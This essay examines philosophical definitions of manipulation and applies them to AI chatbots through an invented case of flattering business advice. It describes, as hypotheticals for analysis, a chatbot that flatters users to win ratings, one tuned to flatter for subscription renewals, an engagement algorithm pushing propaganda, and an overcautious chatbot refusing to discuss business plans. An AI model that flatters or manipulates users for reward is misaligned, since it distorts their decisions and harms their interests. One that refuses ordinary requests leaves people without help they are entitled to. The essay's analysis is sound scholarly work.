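# Unintended and deliberate influence of AI systems on their users

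## What counts as influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is any change in what a person believes, feels or chooses that another party's behaviour brings about, whether welcome or not. People go to chatbots for information, advice and company, and the answers influence them in all these ways. Sometimes the company behind a chatbot intended this influence, and sometimes nobody did. Some of it looks like manipulation, a concept that philosophers have been trying to define since the 1970s, mostly with human manipulators in mind. Whether an influence is intended and whether it is manipulative are separate questions that are easily confused.

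In an invented example, Ruth works in a payroll office and wants to start a business that rents out board games by post. She pastes her plan into a chatbot and asks whether it is any good. The plan is bad because postage in both directions would cost more than the rental fee, which a careful reader would notice within a minute. The chatbot replies that the idea is original, that the market is ready for it and that Ruth clearly has the drive to succeed. A week later she gives notice at work. This story has four versions, which differ only in how the chatbot's reply came about.

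- Version A: the praise was luck. A chatbot composes its reply by drawing each piece of text at random from a range of likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. This chatbot nearly always spots the postage problem, and on this occasion the draw went the other way.
- Version B: the praise was a habit. Users had rated earlier answers and had given better ratings to flattering ones, and training on those ratings left the chatbot praising good and bad plans alike. Nobody at the company wanted this.
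- Version C: the praise was a means. During the conversation the system worked out that praise would earn a good rating from Ruth, and it chose praise for that reason.
- Version D: the praise was company policy. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains a model and decides how to tune it, had noticed that users who receive praise renew their subscriptions, and it tuned the chatbot accordingly.

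These versions are easier to tell apart if you know how developers build a chatbot. They start with a language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing. Each poor prediction adds to a score called the loss, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce it. The resulting model can imitate most of what people write, including sales pitches. Then people rate or compare the model's answers. The developer turns their judgements into another score, the reward, and adjusts the numbers again so that the model more often gives the kinds of answer that receive a high reward.

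*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that both stages of training can produce manipulative behaviour that no designer wanted. The human writing that a model learns to imitate contains manipulation, and a system that learns from approval, clicks or viewing time can sometimes get more of them by manipulating the people who supply them. The paper informally defines a behaviour as having a training incentive if it raises the reward or lowers the loss. A system with too little data or training may never learn to exploit such an incentive.

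Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system does or pursues and what its developer intended. The chatbot in version B is misaligned if its developer wanted frank advice. The definition applies even when the developer's intention is not a decent one.

### Persuasion, coercion and deception

If the chatbot had multiplied out Ruth's postage costs and shown her the total, it would have influenced her, just as the praise did, but by rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons and leaves her to weigh them. Coercion works on a person's options instead. A chatbot that threatened to delete Ruth's files unless she resigned would make her options worse without impairing her judgement. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) reports a definition by Charles Culver and Michael Kligman, in which incentives become coercive when they are so strong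 that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. Deception causes a false belief, and people usually use the word only for false beliefs that somebody meant to cause. Ruth ends up with a false belief about her plan in every version, but in version A "mistake" is the more natural word.

*An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025), the opening chapter of a book-length theory of manipulation, places manipulation somewhere among these three concepts. It is hard to place more exactly because it takes so many forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists tactics that Irving might use on Tonya once his arguments have failed: charming her, exaggerating the advantages, making her feel guilty, nagging, threatening to sulk, or making her doubt her own judgement. Not all of these involve lying. A surgeon can likewise steer a patient towards an operation by saying, truthfully, that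 90% of patients survive it, when hearing that 10% die would have put the patient off.

A working definition of manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that interferes with how a person responds to reasons. Without the condition about interference, the definition would cover far too much. It would include wearing a good suit to a job interview in the hope of making an impression that no argument supports, which hardly anyone would call manipulative. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must also be intentional and about what the interference consists in. The main accounts of manipulation are attempts to answer the second question.

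### Getting round a person's reason

On Cohen's reading of the literature, the most popular idea is that manipulation bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, would be a perfect example of bypassing, because a message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. The real technique almost certainly works far less well. If manipulation required a complete bypass like this, almost nothing would count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that none of Irving's tactics shuts down Tonya's deliberation. The praise did not shut down Ruth's either, since she read it, believed it and wrote a resignation letter after reasoning from it.

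A looser reading counts any non-rational influence as bypassing reason. This would include wearing a suit to an interview, smiling at a clerk, printing a photograph of a smoker's lungs on a cigarette packet, and asking someone to imagine how another person feels. Cohen objects that all speech would then be manipulation, since tone of voice offers no reasons but determines whether "Go on, do as you said!" is an order, a plea or a taunt. He also argues, in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), that argument and non-argumentative influence are often two aspects of the same thing. Counting fitting emotions as part of reason might rescue the account, but we would then need to know which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is close to the original question.

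A case by the philosopher Moti Gorin is a problem even for the seemingly more promising view that manipulation subverts reasoning rather than bypassing it. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, gives him the best available arguments for atheism, intending that Jacques will accept them and kill himself. James has manipulated Jacques, although Jacques's reasoning works perfectly throughout.

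Gorin concluded that a manipulator deliberately uses influence that doesn't track reasons, and that this can happen in four ways. The manipulator may think the target lacks good reason to do what he wants. He may think there is good reason but not be motivated by it. He may be motivated by it but get the target to act for a different reason. Or he may use means, such as background music, that don't reliably track reasons.

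Cohen's reply to this bears on anyone who asks for advice. David truthfully tells Dina that a party will be full of useful contacts for her, but his motive is that her friend may come along. If Dina had asked him whether to go, Cohen sees no manipulation, because she wanted good advice and got it. If David sought her out, knowing that she was attracted to him, Cohen considers the same advice with the same motive manipulative. None of Gorin's four conditions concerns who started the conversation. People need a prior sense of what manipulation is to know which condition to apply, so they are identifying it by that sense rather than by the definition. Ruth also asked for advice, but her adviser lacks the excuse David has in the harmless version, which is that his advice was good.

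### Hidden influence

Perhaps the interference lies in concealment. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have defended the best-known version of this view, that manipulation is influence the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection, gaslighting and the surgeon's choice of percentage, and it explains why people who discover such influence feel they have been played.

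Guilt trips and nagging are the obvious counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden, since both are hard to miss. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, also holds that manipulation is sometimes overt. A defender of the hidden-influence view can answer that once I see what you are doing, your pressure becomes one more consideration for me to weigh. If I still give in, either you have coerced me or I have acted on a bad reason, and neither is manipulation. This answer is consistent, but it means that several of the tactics people would name first don't count as manipulation. Others make the weaker claim that only the manipulator's purpose has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone has no hidden purpose.

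Machines raise a different difficulty for this account. Ruth can see that the reply is favourable and knows that this may sway her, but in versions B and D she can't see why it is favourable. Carroll and colleagues suggest that many AI systems may already count as covert because people understand so little of how they work, and add that the designers don't fully understand them either. Asking users whether a system changed their behaviour doesn't settle much, because the question leads them towards yes. But if ignorance of the mechanism were enough to make influence covert, a frank answer about postage would be covert too, since Ruth understands its origins no better. To separate good advice from bad, the account has to count only hidden facts that would change how Ruth treats the advice if she knew them, such as the link between praise and renewals in version D.

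### Trickery

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of those standards. Anne Barnhill's variant adds that falling short typically doesn't serve the target's interests. Shakespeare's Iago is the best example for both accounts, and Jongepier and Klenk also use him as their standard example in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. Iago plants a handkerchief, which gives Othello a false belief and makes him jealous without any basis in fact.

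This account works well for the cases that the bypass view got wrong. The photograph on the cigarette packet makes people afraid of something they have good reason to fear, so it puts them in a better position to choose. The account also fits Ruth's situation well. The praise gave her a false belief and more confidence than the plan deserved, and it drew her attention to her own drive and away from the price of postage.

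Nagging and emotional blackmail are problems for the trickery account too, since their targets need not believe or feel anything faulty. The friend who threatens to sulk really will sulk. Another problem is a case that Cohen devised as an objection to Gorin. Michael has excellent career advice for Rachel and intends to follow it himself. He knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he gives the advice in a flat voice to hide his own plans. He is helping her respond to a good reason, but Cohen still judges that he manipulates her. A defender of the trickery account could say that Michael leaves Rachel with a false impression about himself. That seems right, but the impression improves her decision, which is an odd result for an account that explains manipulation as leading people astray.

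Philosophers also disagree over whose standards count. Noggle and Claudia Mills look to what the influencer regards as a faulty belief or a bad reason, while Jason Hanna looks to what is faulty in fact. The two standards usually agree when one person influences another, but they diverge immediately when the influencer is a chatbot. To apply the influencer's standard, we would first have to establish what, if anything, the system takes to be true about Ruth's plan. By the factual standard, the unlucky draw of version A leaves her in the same state as version C, and only the word "try" in the definition distinguishes the two cases.

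### Pressure, and the search for something in common

Some writers explain nagging, sulking and blackmail as manipulation through pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who lets a patient see that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. On this account, manipulation lies between rational persuasion and coercion on a scale of increasing pressure. Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, however, and most writers on pressure claim only that it is one way of manipulating people. The praise in Ruth's case doesn't pressure her either, but a chatbot that brought the business up again every time she wavered would.

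Joel Rudinow had already combined trickery and pressure in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception "or by playing upon a supposed weakness" of the target. His definition covers more cases than either half alone, but it doesn't explain why one word should apply to both. Noggle offers an explanation in a 2025 book, arguing that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure induces a failure of will, in which the target gives in against her better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether people will find the claim about pressure convincing. One reason for doubt is that a patient who takes a pill to humour his doctor may have sensibly judged that the doctor's goodwill is worth it.

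Cohen concludes that no definition will work. In the third chapter of *Manipulation* (2025), he treats manipulation as a cluster concept, one with a set of criteria, none of which is necessary. The image of operating a person like a machine unites them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the criteria as an intention to influence someone in that way, getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, effects the target doesn't want, and departure from what one would expect in the situation. The more of these an influence has, and the more strongly it has them, the closer it is to a clear case of manipulation.

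The variety of the examples is the best argument for this view, which also puts the four versions of Ruth's case in a plausible order. In all four, she loses a job and the system departs from what anyone expects of an adviser. Versions B, C and D also play on her wish to hear good things about her plan, for reasons she can't see. Version D adds a developer's intention, and version C adds a system's intention, if systems can have intentions. Version A has only the features common to all four, so it is a marginal case.

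A cluster account of manipulation is hard to refute by counterexample, which helps its defenders but is also a reason for some suspicion. The most likely objection is that it includes too much. Cohen counts it as manipulation to soothe a shy person's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go smoothly, and many people would disagree. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, also point out a moral problem, which is that if manipulative acts share no common element, no single moral reason can count against them all. Barnhill advises worrying less about the label and asking which feature of an influence provoked the charge and whether that feature is objectionable. This is sound practice for chatbots, but people who write rules will still need a definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate one, aimed at the kinds of manipulation fit for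 regulation, is good enough for law.

### Why it is wrong, when it is wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. An interrogator who plays on a bomber's feelings to find the bomb has probably done the right thing. On the common view, manipulation is presumed wrong, but other considerations can outweigh that presumption or, as with a bluff at cards, cancel it altogether. It is less clear what justifies the presumption.

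Harm is the simplest candidate, and Ruth's lost salary is a harm by most definitions. Under one that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms a person if she would on balance have been better off without it. But suppose a games publisher hears about the failing business and hires her at twice her old pay. By that definition the praise did her no harm, yet in version D she could still object to what the company did. The same goes for manipulation meant to benefit its target. Few people think the argument over paternalistic "nudges" is settled by showing that the nudges help.

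Most writers therefore turn to autonomy, a person's capacity to run her life by her own judgment. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that online manipulation can damage people's economic interests but does deeper harm to their autonomy. This is plausible in Ruth's case, because she wanted to decide about her job on the merits of her plan, and the praise distorted her view of those merits.

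Sarah Buss has given the best-known argument against the view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. She argues that manipulation leaves the decision to its target, and usually depends on her making one. She also argues that an autonomous person wouldn't want a life without manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. One reply to the first point is that false information makes a person worse at reaching the ends she has chosen, which is a loss of autonomy of some kind. In a harder case, Tonya has resolved to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. He has protected her autonomy, yet it would have been better to do so honestly. An autonomy theorist can reply that he weakened her autonomy for an evening in order to save it for years. That answer works, but it makes the wrong depend on a brief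 loss of autonomy that Tonya herself may not mind.

Ruth has the same false belief in all four versions of her case, and it does the same damage to her ability to run her own life. If that damage were the whole wrong, she would be wronged as much in the version with the unlucky draw as in the one where the company tuned for renewals. Most people will think version D is worse, so the difference must come from how somebody treated her. Mills says a manipulator uses reasons as levers, caring whether they will move the target but not whether they are good. In Massimo Renzo's Kantian account of the idea, the manipulator makes a person's own capacity for choice serve the manipulator's ends.

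Cohen also resists this. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), he denies that manipulation necessarily disrespects anyone, and in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (forthcoming), he argues that no wrong-making feature is present in every case of it. His evidence is the tact and small pretences that people need in order to cooperate at all. This is persuasive about tact but does little to defend the company in version D, which was not smoothing anything over for Ruth's sake. Sophie Gibert argues that the wrong lies in whatever independent right the manipulator infringes. On her view, the question is whether a paying customer who requests an assessment has a right to an honest one.

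### Three questions about one reply

The accounts of manipulation repeatedly distinguish three things that the phrase "a manipulative chatbot" combines. The first is what the reply did to Ruth, including whether it gave her reasons or interfered with her reasoning, whether she could have noticed, and what she lost by it. The second is why the system produced that reply, whether by chance, from a trained habit or through some calculation of its effect. The third is what the developer wanted, knew or failed to check. The reply affects Ruth in the same way in all four versions, while the cause of the reply and the developer's part in it vary, so studying Ruth alone could not show which version she was in.

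Carroll and colleagues propose four axes for describing manipulation by AI systems, which cover two of the questions: harm and covertness concern the person, while incentive and intent concern the system. By "intent" they mean that the system can be understood as planning around an effect, and they make no claim about whether it has a mind. They deliberately leave out the developer's state of mind because their subject is manipulation that no human intended, but they insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build.

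"Misaligned" and "manipulative" therefore mean different things. Calling a chatbot misaligned compares its behaviour with its developer's intention, regardless of its effect on Ruth. The word "manipulative" describes how it influenced her, and perhaps what lay behind the influence. The chatbot in version D is aligned, because it does exactly what its developer wanted, but Ruth has a strong case that the company used it to manipulate her. The chatbot in version C is misaligned, assuming the developer wanted honest advice, and on most accounts it is also manipulative. A chatbot that refused to discuss business plans out of excessive caution would be misaligned but not manipulative. One that worked through the postage costs, as its developer intended, would be neither, even if Ruth gave up her dream as a result.

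Version B is harder to classify. The chatbot is misaligned, since nobody wanted it to flatter, and it uses Ruth's hopes to steer her away from the facts as effectively as a deliberate flatterer would. Whether it manipulates her depends on whether manipulation requires a person or system that intends it.

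## Whether manipulation requires an intention

There is a short argument that no chatbot could have manipulated Ruth, whatever it wrote to her. It has three premises:

1. To manipulate someone is to try to get her to do, think or feel something.
2. Trying requires an intention.
3. A chatbot has no intentions.

If all three are true, a chatbot can't manipulate anyone. It can only be a tool that somebody else uses to manipulate people, or a cause of their mistakes in the way that fog causes collisions. The company in version D would be manipulating Ruth through its chatbot. In version B, where the praise was a trained habit, nobody would have manipulated her.

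Whether chatbots have intentions depends partly on how they work. The other two premises are about what it is to manipulate or to try, and they apply to people as much as to machines. Philosophers were debating them well before chatbots became a concern.

### What a manipulator has to intend

Marcia Baron treats whether manipulation requires an intention as a question about *mens rea*, the criminal law term for a guilty state of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a manipulator aims to get another person to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. He is reckless in that he has too little concern for the other person as an agent who makes up her own mind. Baron adds that he needn't be aware of having this aim.

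This requirement is fairly weak. Suppose Greg sells used cars by saying whatever comes to mind that might close the sale, true or not. He doesn't aim to mislead people or sell them the wrong car, and he is happy for them if the car suits them. Most people would still call him manipulative, and Baron's definition includes him.

Greg is a doubtful case of manipulation under stronger requirements. Robert Noggle's 1996 trickery account seems to require that the manipulator want his target to end up with a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Massimo Renzo (2025) defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, to make them act against those reasons or on the wrong ones. Greg is willing to do this, but it isn't his plan. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, however, Noggle now calls the case against requiring an intention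 to lead people astray compelling.

Kate Manne argues that people can manipulate others without knowing it. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should, and the presents make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, but it seems plausible that her generosity is a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

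Someone who thinks manipulation has to be conscious can deny that Joan manipulates anybody, but they would also have to deny it in more familiar cases. Small children seem to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated intentions. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, describes manipulation as an integral part of how some patients with personality disorders deal with other people. A theory on which neither group can manipulate would be hard to believe, even if we blame them less for manipulating people.

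Anyone who thinks Joan is manipulating her relatives presumably thinks that at some level she wants them to feel bad about neglecting her. If she turned out to give equally lavish presents to the postman and to the niece who visits every Sunday, the suspicion would fade, although the neglectful relatives would feel just as guilty. So Joan still has an aim, and we infer it from the pattern of her behaviour because she can't report it herself. Her case therefore doesn't show that manipulation can occur without an aim, as is sometimes supposed. This doesn't refute the first two premises, but it makes the third harder to defend. If an aim doesn't require awareness, a chatbot's presumed lack of awareness doesn't prove that it has no aims.

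### Manipulation without a manipulator

Allen Wood rejects the intention requirement and holds that there can be manipulation without a manipulator, while Anne Barnhill leaves the question open. Wood's position is easier to accept because "manipulation" can mean either what one person does or what happens to another. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) develops a theory of the second sense and holds that a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way.

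Klenk's main example is Othello. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago had brought him to it. If Iago had instead been honest and Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, the story would still be a tragedy, but nobody would call Othello manipulated. Klenk concludes that injustice distinguishes the first case from the second, and he allows that the injustice in manipulation may be small, as when someone sulks to get a partner's attention.

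He then imagines that Iago turns out to be a cyborg like Ava, the android in the film *Ex Machina*, who pretends to love an engineer so that he will help her escape. Whatever was wrong with Othello's state of mind would still be wrong with it. That seems true, but Ava has a plan and so, presumably, does the cyborg Iago. The example therefore shows that a manipulator needn't be human, but not that it can lack intentions. For that, we would have to imagine an Iago whose remarks about Desdemona were caused by a loose wire, and Othello's position would then start to look like the dreamer's.

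Ordinary language doesn't settle the matter either. A misprinted map can mislead a walker but can't lie to her, because lying requires an intention and misleading doesn't. The dispute is about whether "manipulate" works like "mislead" or like "lie", and people use it both ways. They say that slot machines manipulate gamblers, though if pressed, many would say they meant the people who design the machines.

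The main objection to dropping the intention requirement is that far too many things would then count as manipulation. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson raise it in *Manipulative Machines* (2022), although they are looking for an account of manipulation that does not require intention. In their example, a superstitious walker sees a streak of mud and becomes frightened. The mud influences her without giving her any reason to be afraid, but it does not manipulate her.

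A later blog post, Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), gives a human example. Daniel has been sober for three months, having left a relationship in which both partners drank too much. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his judgement. If manipulation were just influence that bypasses a person's reason, the stranger would have manipulated Daniel simply by looking like his former partner.

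### The explanatory condition

An intention requirement excludes the mud and the stranger at once, since neither is trying to do anything. Pepp and her co-authors exclude them by a different route. On their account, a feature or behaviour counts as manipulative when two things are true of it:

- it tends to influence what others do in ways that bypass their rational decision-making; and
- this tendency is part of the explanation of why the feature or behaviour is there.

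The second clause is the explanatory condition. The streak of mud is there because of rain and boots, not because it can frighten superstitious people. Likewise, the stranger's effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger's face looks as it does.

The same Cardiff University post describes a made-up case that meets the condition. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people. It measures interest by how long they watch and how often they click. After some training, it shows Americans of all political views propaganda videos urging insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others are appalled, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not expect this, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

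The explanatory condition therefore replaces the manipulator's intention with a fact about the system's history, so two systems with identical outputs can differ in whether they manipulate. Suppose a clerk at a chatbot company swaps two columns in a spreadsheet, so that training rewards the answers users disliked, and these happen to be the flattering ones. The resulting chatbot flatters everybody, but not because flattery works on people. Under the explanatory condition, it doesn't manipulate them, however much damage it does.

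In version A, the praise came up by chance and its effect on people plays no part in explaining it, so the chatbot didn't manipulate Ruth. Version C satisfies the condition most clearly, because the system chose praise for the effect it would have on her. Version D satisfies it because the company decided to tune the system for renewals, and the company is also a manipulator there in the ordinary sense.

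The condition was made for cases like version B, but whether version B meets it depends on why earlier users rated praise highly. Their ratings led the chatbot to praise plans, so the influence of praise on those ratings explains the habit, whereas the influence we care about is on Ruth's decision to resign. If the earlier users rated the praise highly because it had convinced them that their own bad plans were good, then the same kind of influence explains the habit and harmed Ruth. But they may have seen through the praise and enjoyed it anyway. The habit would then exist because praise is pleasant, and its tendency to mislead would be a by-product that doesn't help explain it. Most real training data probably contains ratings from both kinds of user, and since the condition only requires a partial explanation, version B will usually meet it.

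The word "partial" also raises a problem for version A. The draw was random, but the system may have learned to make praise a likely reply from human letters and reviews, whose authors often flattered people because flattery works. The tendency of praise to influence people would then partly explain the reply, though only remotely. Pepp and her co-authors need some limit on how remote the explanation can be, or version A will count as manipulation, along with much else that a language model has learned from people.

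Animals raise a further worry. Suppose breeders have for generations kept the puppies whose faces they found hardest to resist. A puppy's pleading look now bypasses its owner's judgement about whether to feed it again, and the look exists partly because such looks have this effect. It therefore satisfies both clauses. People do say that their dogs manipulate them, but usually with a smile, and a defender of the intention requirement will say the smile shows that they are using the word loosely.

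### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk's account of manipulation also doesn't require an intention. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), he describes manipulation as influence that aims to be effective and whose means are not explained by an aim of revealing reasons to the person. A typical manipulator wants something from someone and uses whatever works, without caring whether it is a lie or the truth.

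Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters as Harry Frankfurt describes them, who, unlike liars, don't care whether what they say is true. He at first called manipulators "careless", but dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and many of them plan with great care. Iago, for example, worked hard on his scheme and was indifferent only to whether Othello had good reason for what he came to believe.

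The aim in this definition need not be an intention. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk replaces intentions with functions. A feature's function is the job that explains why it is there. Some websites make it easy to subscribe and exhausting to cancel, a design known as a roach motel. Its function is to keep customers from leaving, even if no particular person at the firm ever decided on it. The function of a video site's "watch next" suggestion is to keep people on the site. Another of his posts, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024), accepts that saying such a system wants your time is a metaphor, but argues that the functional explanation supports the metaphor.

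Klenk can appeal to functions to maintain that manipulation is never an accident. He had written in a footnote to his 2021 paper on online manipulation that it didn't seem right to count unintentional covert influence as manipulation. But a feature can be there for a purpose that nobody had in mind, which makes it neither intended nor accidental. He gives the example of a web designer who uses software that tests several versions of a page and automatically keeps the one that sells most. That version may contain tricks that the designer never looked at. She wanted an effective page and didn't ask how it worked, so she acts manipulatively although she never meant to trick anyone.

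One of Klenk's arguments against intention-based accounts is weaker than this. He claims that a fraudster who fakes a message from a child in distress doesn't care about deceiving the parent, only about getting the money. But people intend their means as well as their ends. The fraud fails unless the parent believes the message, so the fraudster intends the false belief, even if he takes no pleasure in it. Greg the car salesman and the web designer are better examples for Klenk, because their methods would suit them just as well if nobody ended up with a false belief.

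Surprisingly, the view implies that someone can manipulate people by giving them sound arguments. Moti Gorin described a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks this will win the election. Klenk counts her as a manipulator because she would change tactics if something else worked better. Pepp and her co-authors would not, at least while she sticks to arguments, because arguments don't bypass anyone's reason.

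This is awkward when the influencer is a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot had told Ruth about the postage, and gives such answers because users tend to rate them highly. Like the flattering answer, the frank one would then be there because it earns ratings, so it would be manipulative too. Klenk sees the danger that all generative AI will count as manipulative, which he says would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

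One way to avoid this, which Klenk suggests, is to compare what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons to that user, and to treat a discrepancy as a sign of indifference. The frank answer about postage passes this test and the praise fails it. But the politician also passes, because a sincere politician would have used the same arguments. She is therefore manipulative under the definition but not under the test, and it is hard to keep both without explaining why her case is special.

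The other way is to look more closely at what earned the reward. Revealing reasons is part of what the chatbot's answers are for if the raters checked the arithmetic and gave high marks for getting it right, but not if they only recorded how pleased they were. This seems the better repair, since it makes the verdict depend on how the developer trained the system rather than condemning or excusing all chatbots. However, someone has to find out what the raters were responding to.

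### What people would endorse

A third approach defines manipulation by its effect on people, regardless of the manipulator's mind or the history of the behaviour. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* counts a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and as deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Ruth would not have endorsed resigning if she had known what the postage would cost and had taken a weekend to think about it. The praise was therefore manipulative in every version of her case, including the one where it was a fluke.

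The definition covers only statements, so it excludes the streak of mud, but it has trouble with honest mistakes. A misprint in a railway timetable can lead a passenger away from the train she would have chosen, and few people would call that manipulation. Tarsney has a partial answer, because he is proposing a standard for AI-generated content and argues that it should be stricter than the one we ordinarily apply to people. We excuse a friend's honest mistake partly because we know her and can ask her about it, and a company whose chatbot talks to strangers may deserve less leniency. But a stricter standard for what a system may do to people is not obviously an account of manipulation. Someone could accept the standard and still call the flattering fluke a mistake rather than manipulation.

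The test's result depends on how much better than real life the semi-ideal conditions are. If they include knowing every relevant fact, almost any incomplete advice will lead someone away from what she would have endorsed. If they include only what Ruth could have looked up in ten minutes, the praise still fails the test, but subtler kinds of steering may pass.

The accounts give the following answers to the question whether the praise in Ruth's case was manipulative.

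| Account | A: luck | B: habit | C: means | D: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim and too little concern (Baron) | No | No | Only if a system can have an aim | Yes, on the company's part |
| Explanatory condition (Pepp and co-authors) | No, unless remote causes count | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference view (Klenk) | No | Yes, if the ratings tracked pleasure | Yes | Yes |
| Semi-ideal choice (Tarsney) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

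### A warning, a tutor and a flatterer

Ruth's case is a poor test of whether these accounts include too much, because something went wrong in all four versions. Three other invented cases test this better.

In one case, a man tells a chatbot that he has poured bleach and limescale remover into the same toilet and that his eyes are stinging. It replies that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas that can kill him and that he must get out now, and he runs. The developer had tried twenty wordings of this warning and kept the one that got people out of the room fastest. That wording worked by frightening them before they had time to think.

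Hardly anyone would call this warning manipulation. Baron's account gives the right answer, since the developer aimed to influence the man but showed every concern for him. Tarsney's does too, because the man would endorse running if he had an hour to read about chlorine. The explanatory condition holds, so the answer depends on whether fear bypasses reason. Pepp and her co-authors could say that fear of poisonous gas is rational, but they would then need a way to tell rational fears from irrational ones. Klenk accepts that a passenger who shouts to warn a driver does nothing wrong. But the developer chose the wording for its effectiveness, and a calmer message might have explained the chemistry better, so the warning was manipulative on a strict reading of the indifference view. Klenk could reply that the frightening words also made the danger vivid, which is one way to reveal a reason.

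The second case is a program that teaches fractions. Its developer tuned it to raise test scores, so it draws cakes, cuts them up and asks pupils to work out why the rule holds. Under the explanatory condition, this is not manipulation, because the cakes engage the pupils' reasoning. Baron and Tarsney would not call it manipulation either. A cartoon owl that weeps when a child misses a day would be manipulative under the explanatory condition, provided the owl is there because the weeping works.

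The tutor raises the same problem for the indifference view as the politician. The program draws cakes because they raise scores, and tuning would have replaced them with mindless drill if drill had done better. One can answer that the cakes raise scores by showing pupils the reasons, so revealing reasons does help to explain why the cakes are there. This seems right about the tutor. But the politician's arguments also win votes by showing people reasons, so if this answer clears the tutor of manipulation, it ought to clear her too. It may be best to accept that she is not manipulating anyone. She is cynical, but it is not clear that her voters have grounds for complaint until she changes her tactics.

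The third case is Uncle Leo, who praises everyone's cooking. He began as a boy because it got him second helpings, and sixty years later he does it without thinking, even to people who will never cook for him again. He is a human counterpart to version B. He has the habit because flattery worked, but he now gives most of his compliments without any purpose in mind.

This is the case in which the intention requirement most plausibly rules out manipulation. Leo is insincere, and his nieces have learned to ignore him, but most people would hesitate to say that he manipulates them. The explanatory condition and the indifference view both count his compliments as manipulative because of the dinners he ate in childhood. On Tarsney's account, the answer depends on how the praise affects the cook. A niece who keeps making the same curry has lost nothing, but one who opens a restaurant because of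 his praise may have a grievance.

Leo is less of a problem for the intention-free accounts if his habit still gets him fed. If he stopped praising people who never feed him, we would begin to suspect him as we suspect Joan. A chatbot that developers keep retraining on fresh ratings resembles this version of Leo, because its praise persists only if it keeps getting good ratings. A chatbot trained once and then left alone resembles the harmless Leo, who praises people whether or not they feed him. Neither account, as stated, distinguishes between a behaviour that exists because it once worked and one that persists because it still does.

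### Choosing a concept for regulators

So far we have tested each account by whether it fits the cases that people recognise as manipulation, which Klenk calls the narrow criterion for choosing a concept. On a broader criterion, we can also ask what happens if engineers and regulators adopt the concept. Klenk doesn't decide between the two criteria, but he argues that the choice of concept has practical results. For example, a regulator who thinks manipulation is always hidden will demand disclaimers, which do nothing about a subscription that takes an hour to cancel. That definition also puts the burden on victims to get better at spotting manipulation.

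By the broader criterion, there is a good case for dropping intention. The systems that regulators worry about are increasingly choosing what to say without a person approving it. If manipulation requires an intention and nobody had one, rules against manipulation could fail to cover the worst influence on users. Pepp and her co-authors add that defining manipulation without intention directs attention to the right people. Once we call the algorithm manipulative, we can ask whether the company took enough precautions before releasing it, rather than what a particular engineer had in mind.

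The concept can also become too broad to be useful. Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2021 that AI developers define manipulation as anything that works by bypassing reason, by trickery or by pressure, arguing that a broader definition makes systems safer. They conceded that this one might be too broad. Klenk objects that designers who have to avoid everything the definition covers will have too many requirements to meet and no clear idea of what those requirements have in common.

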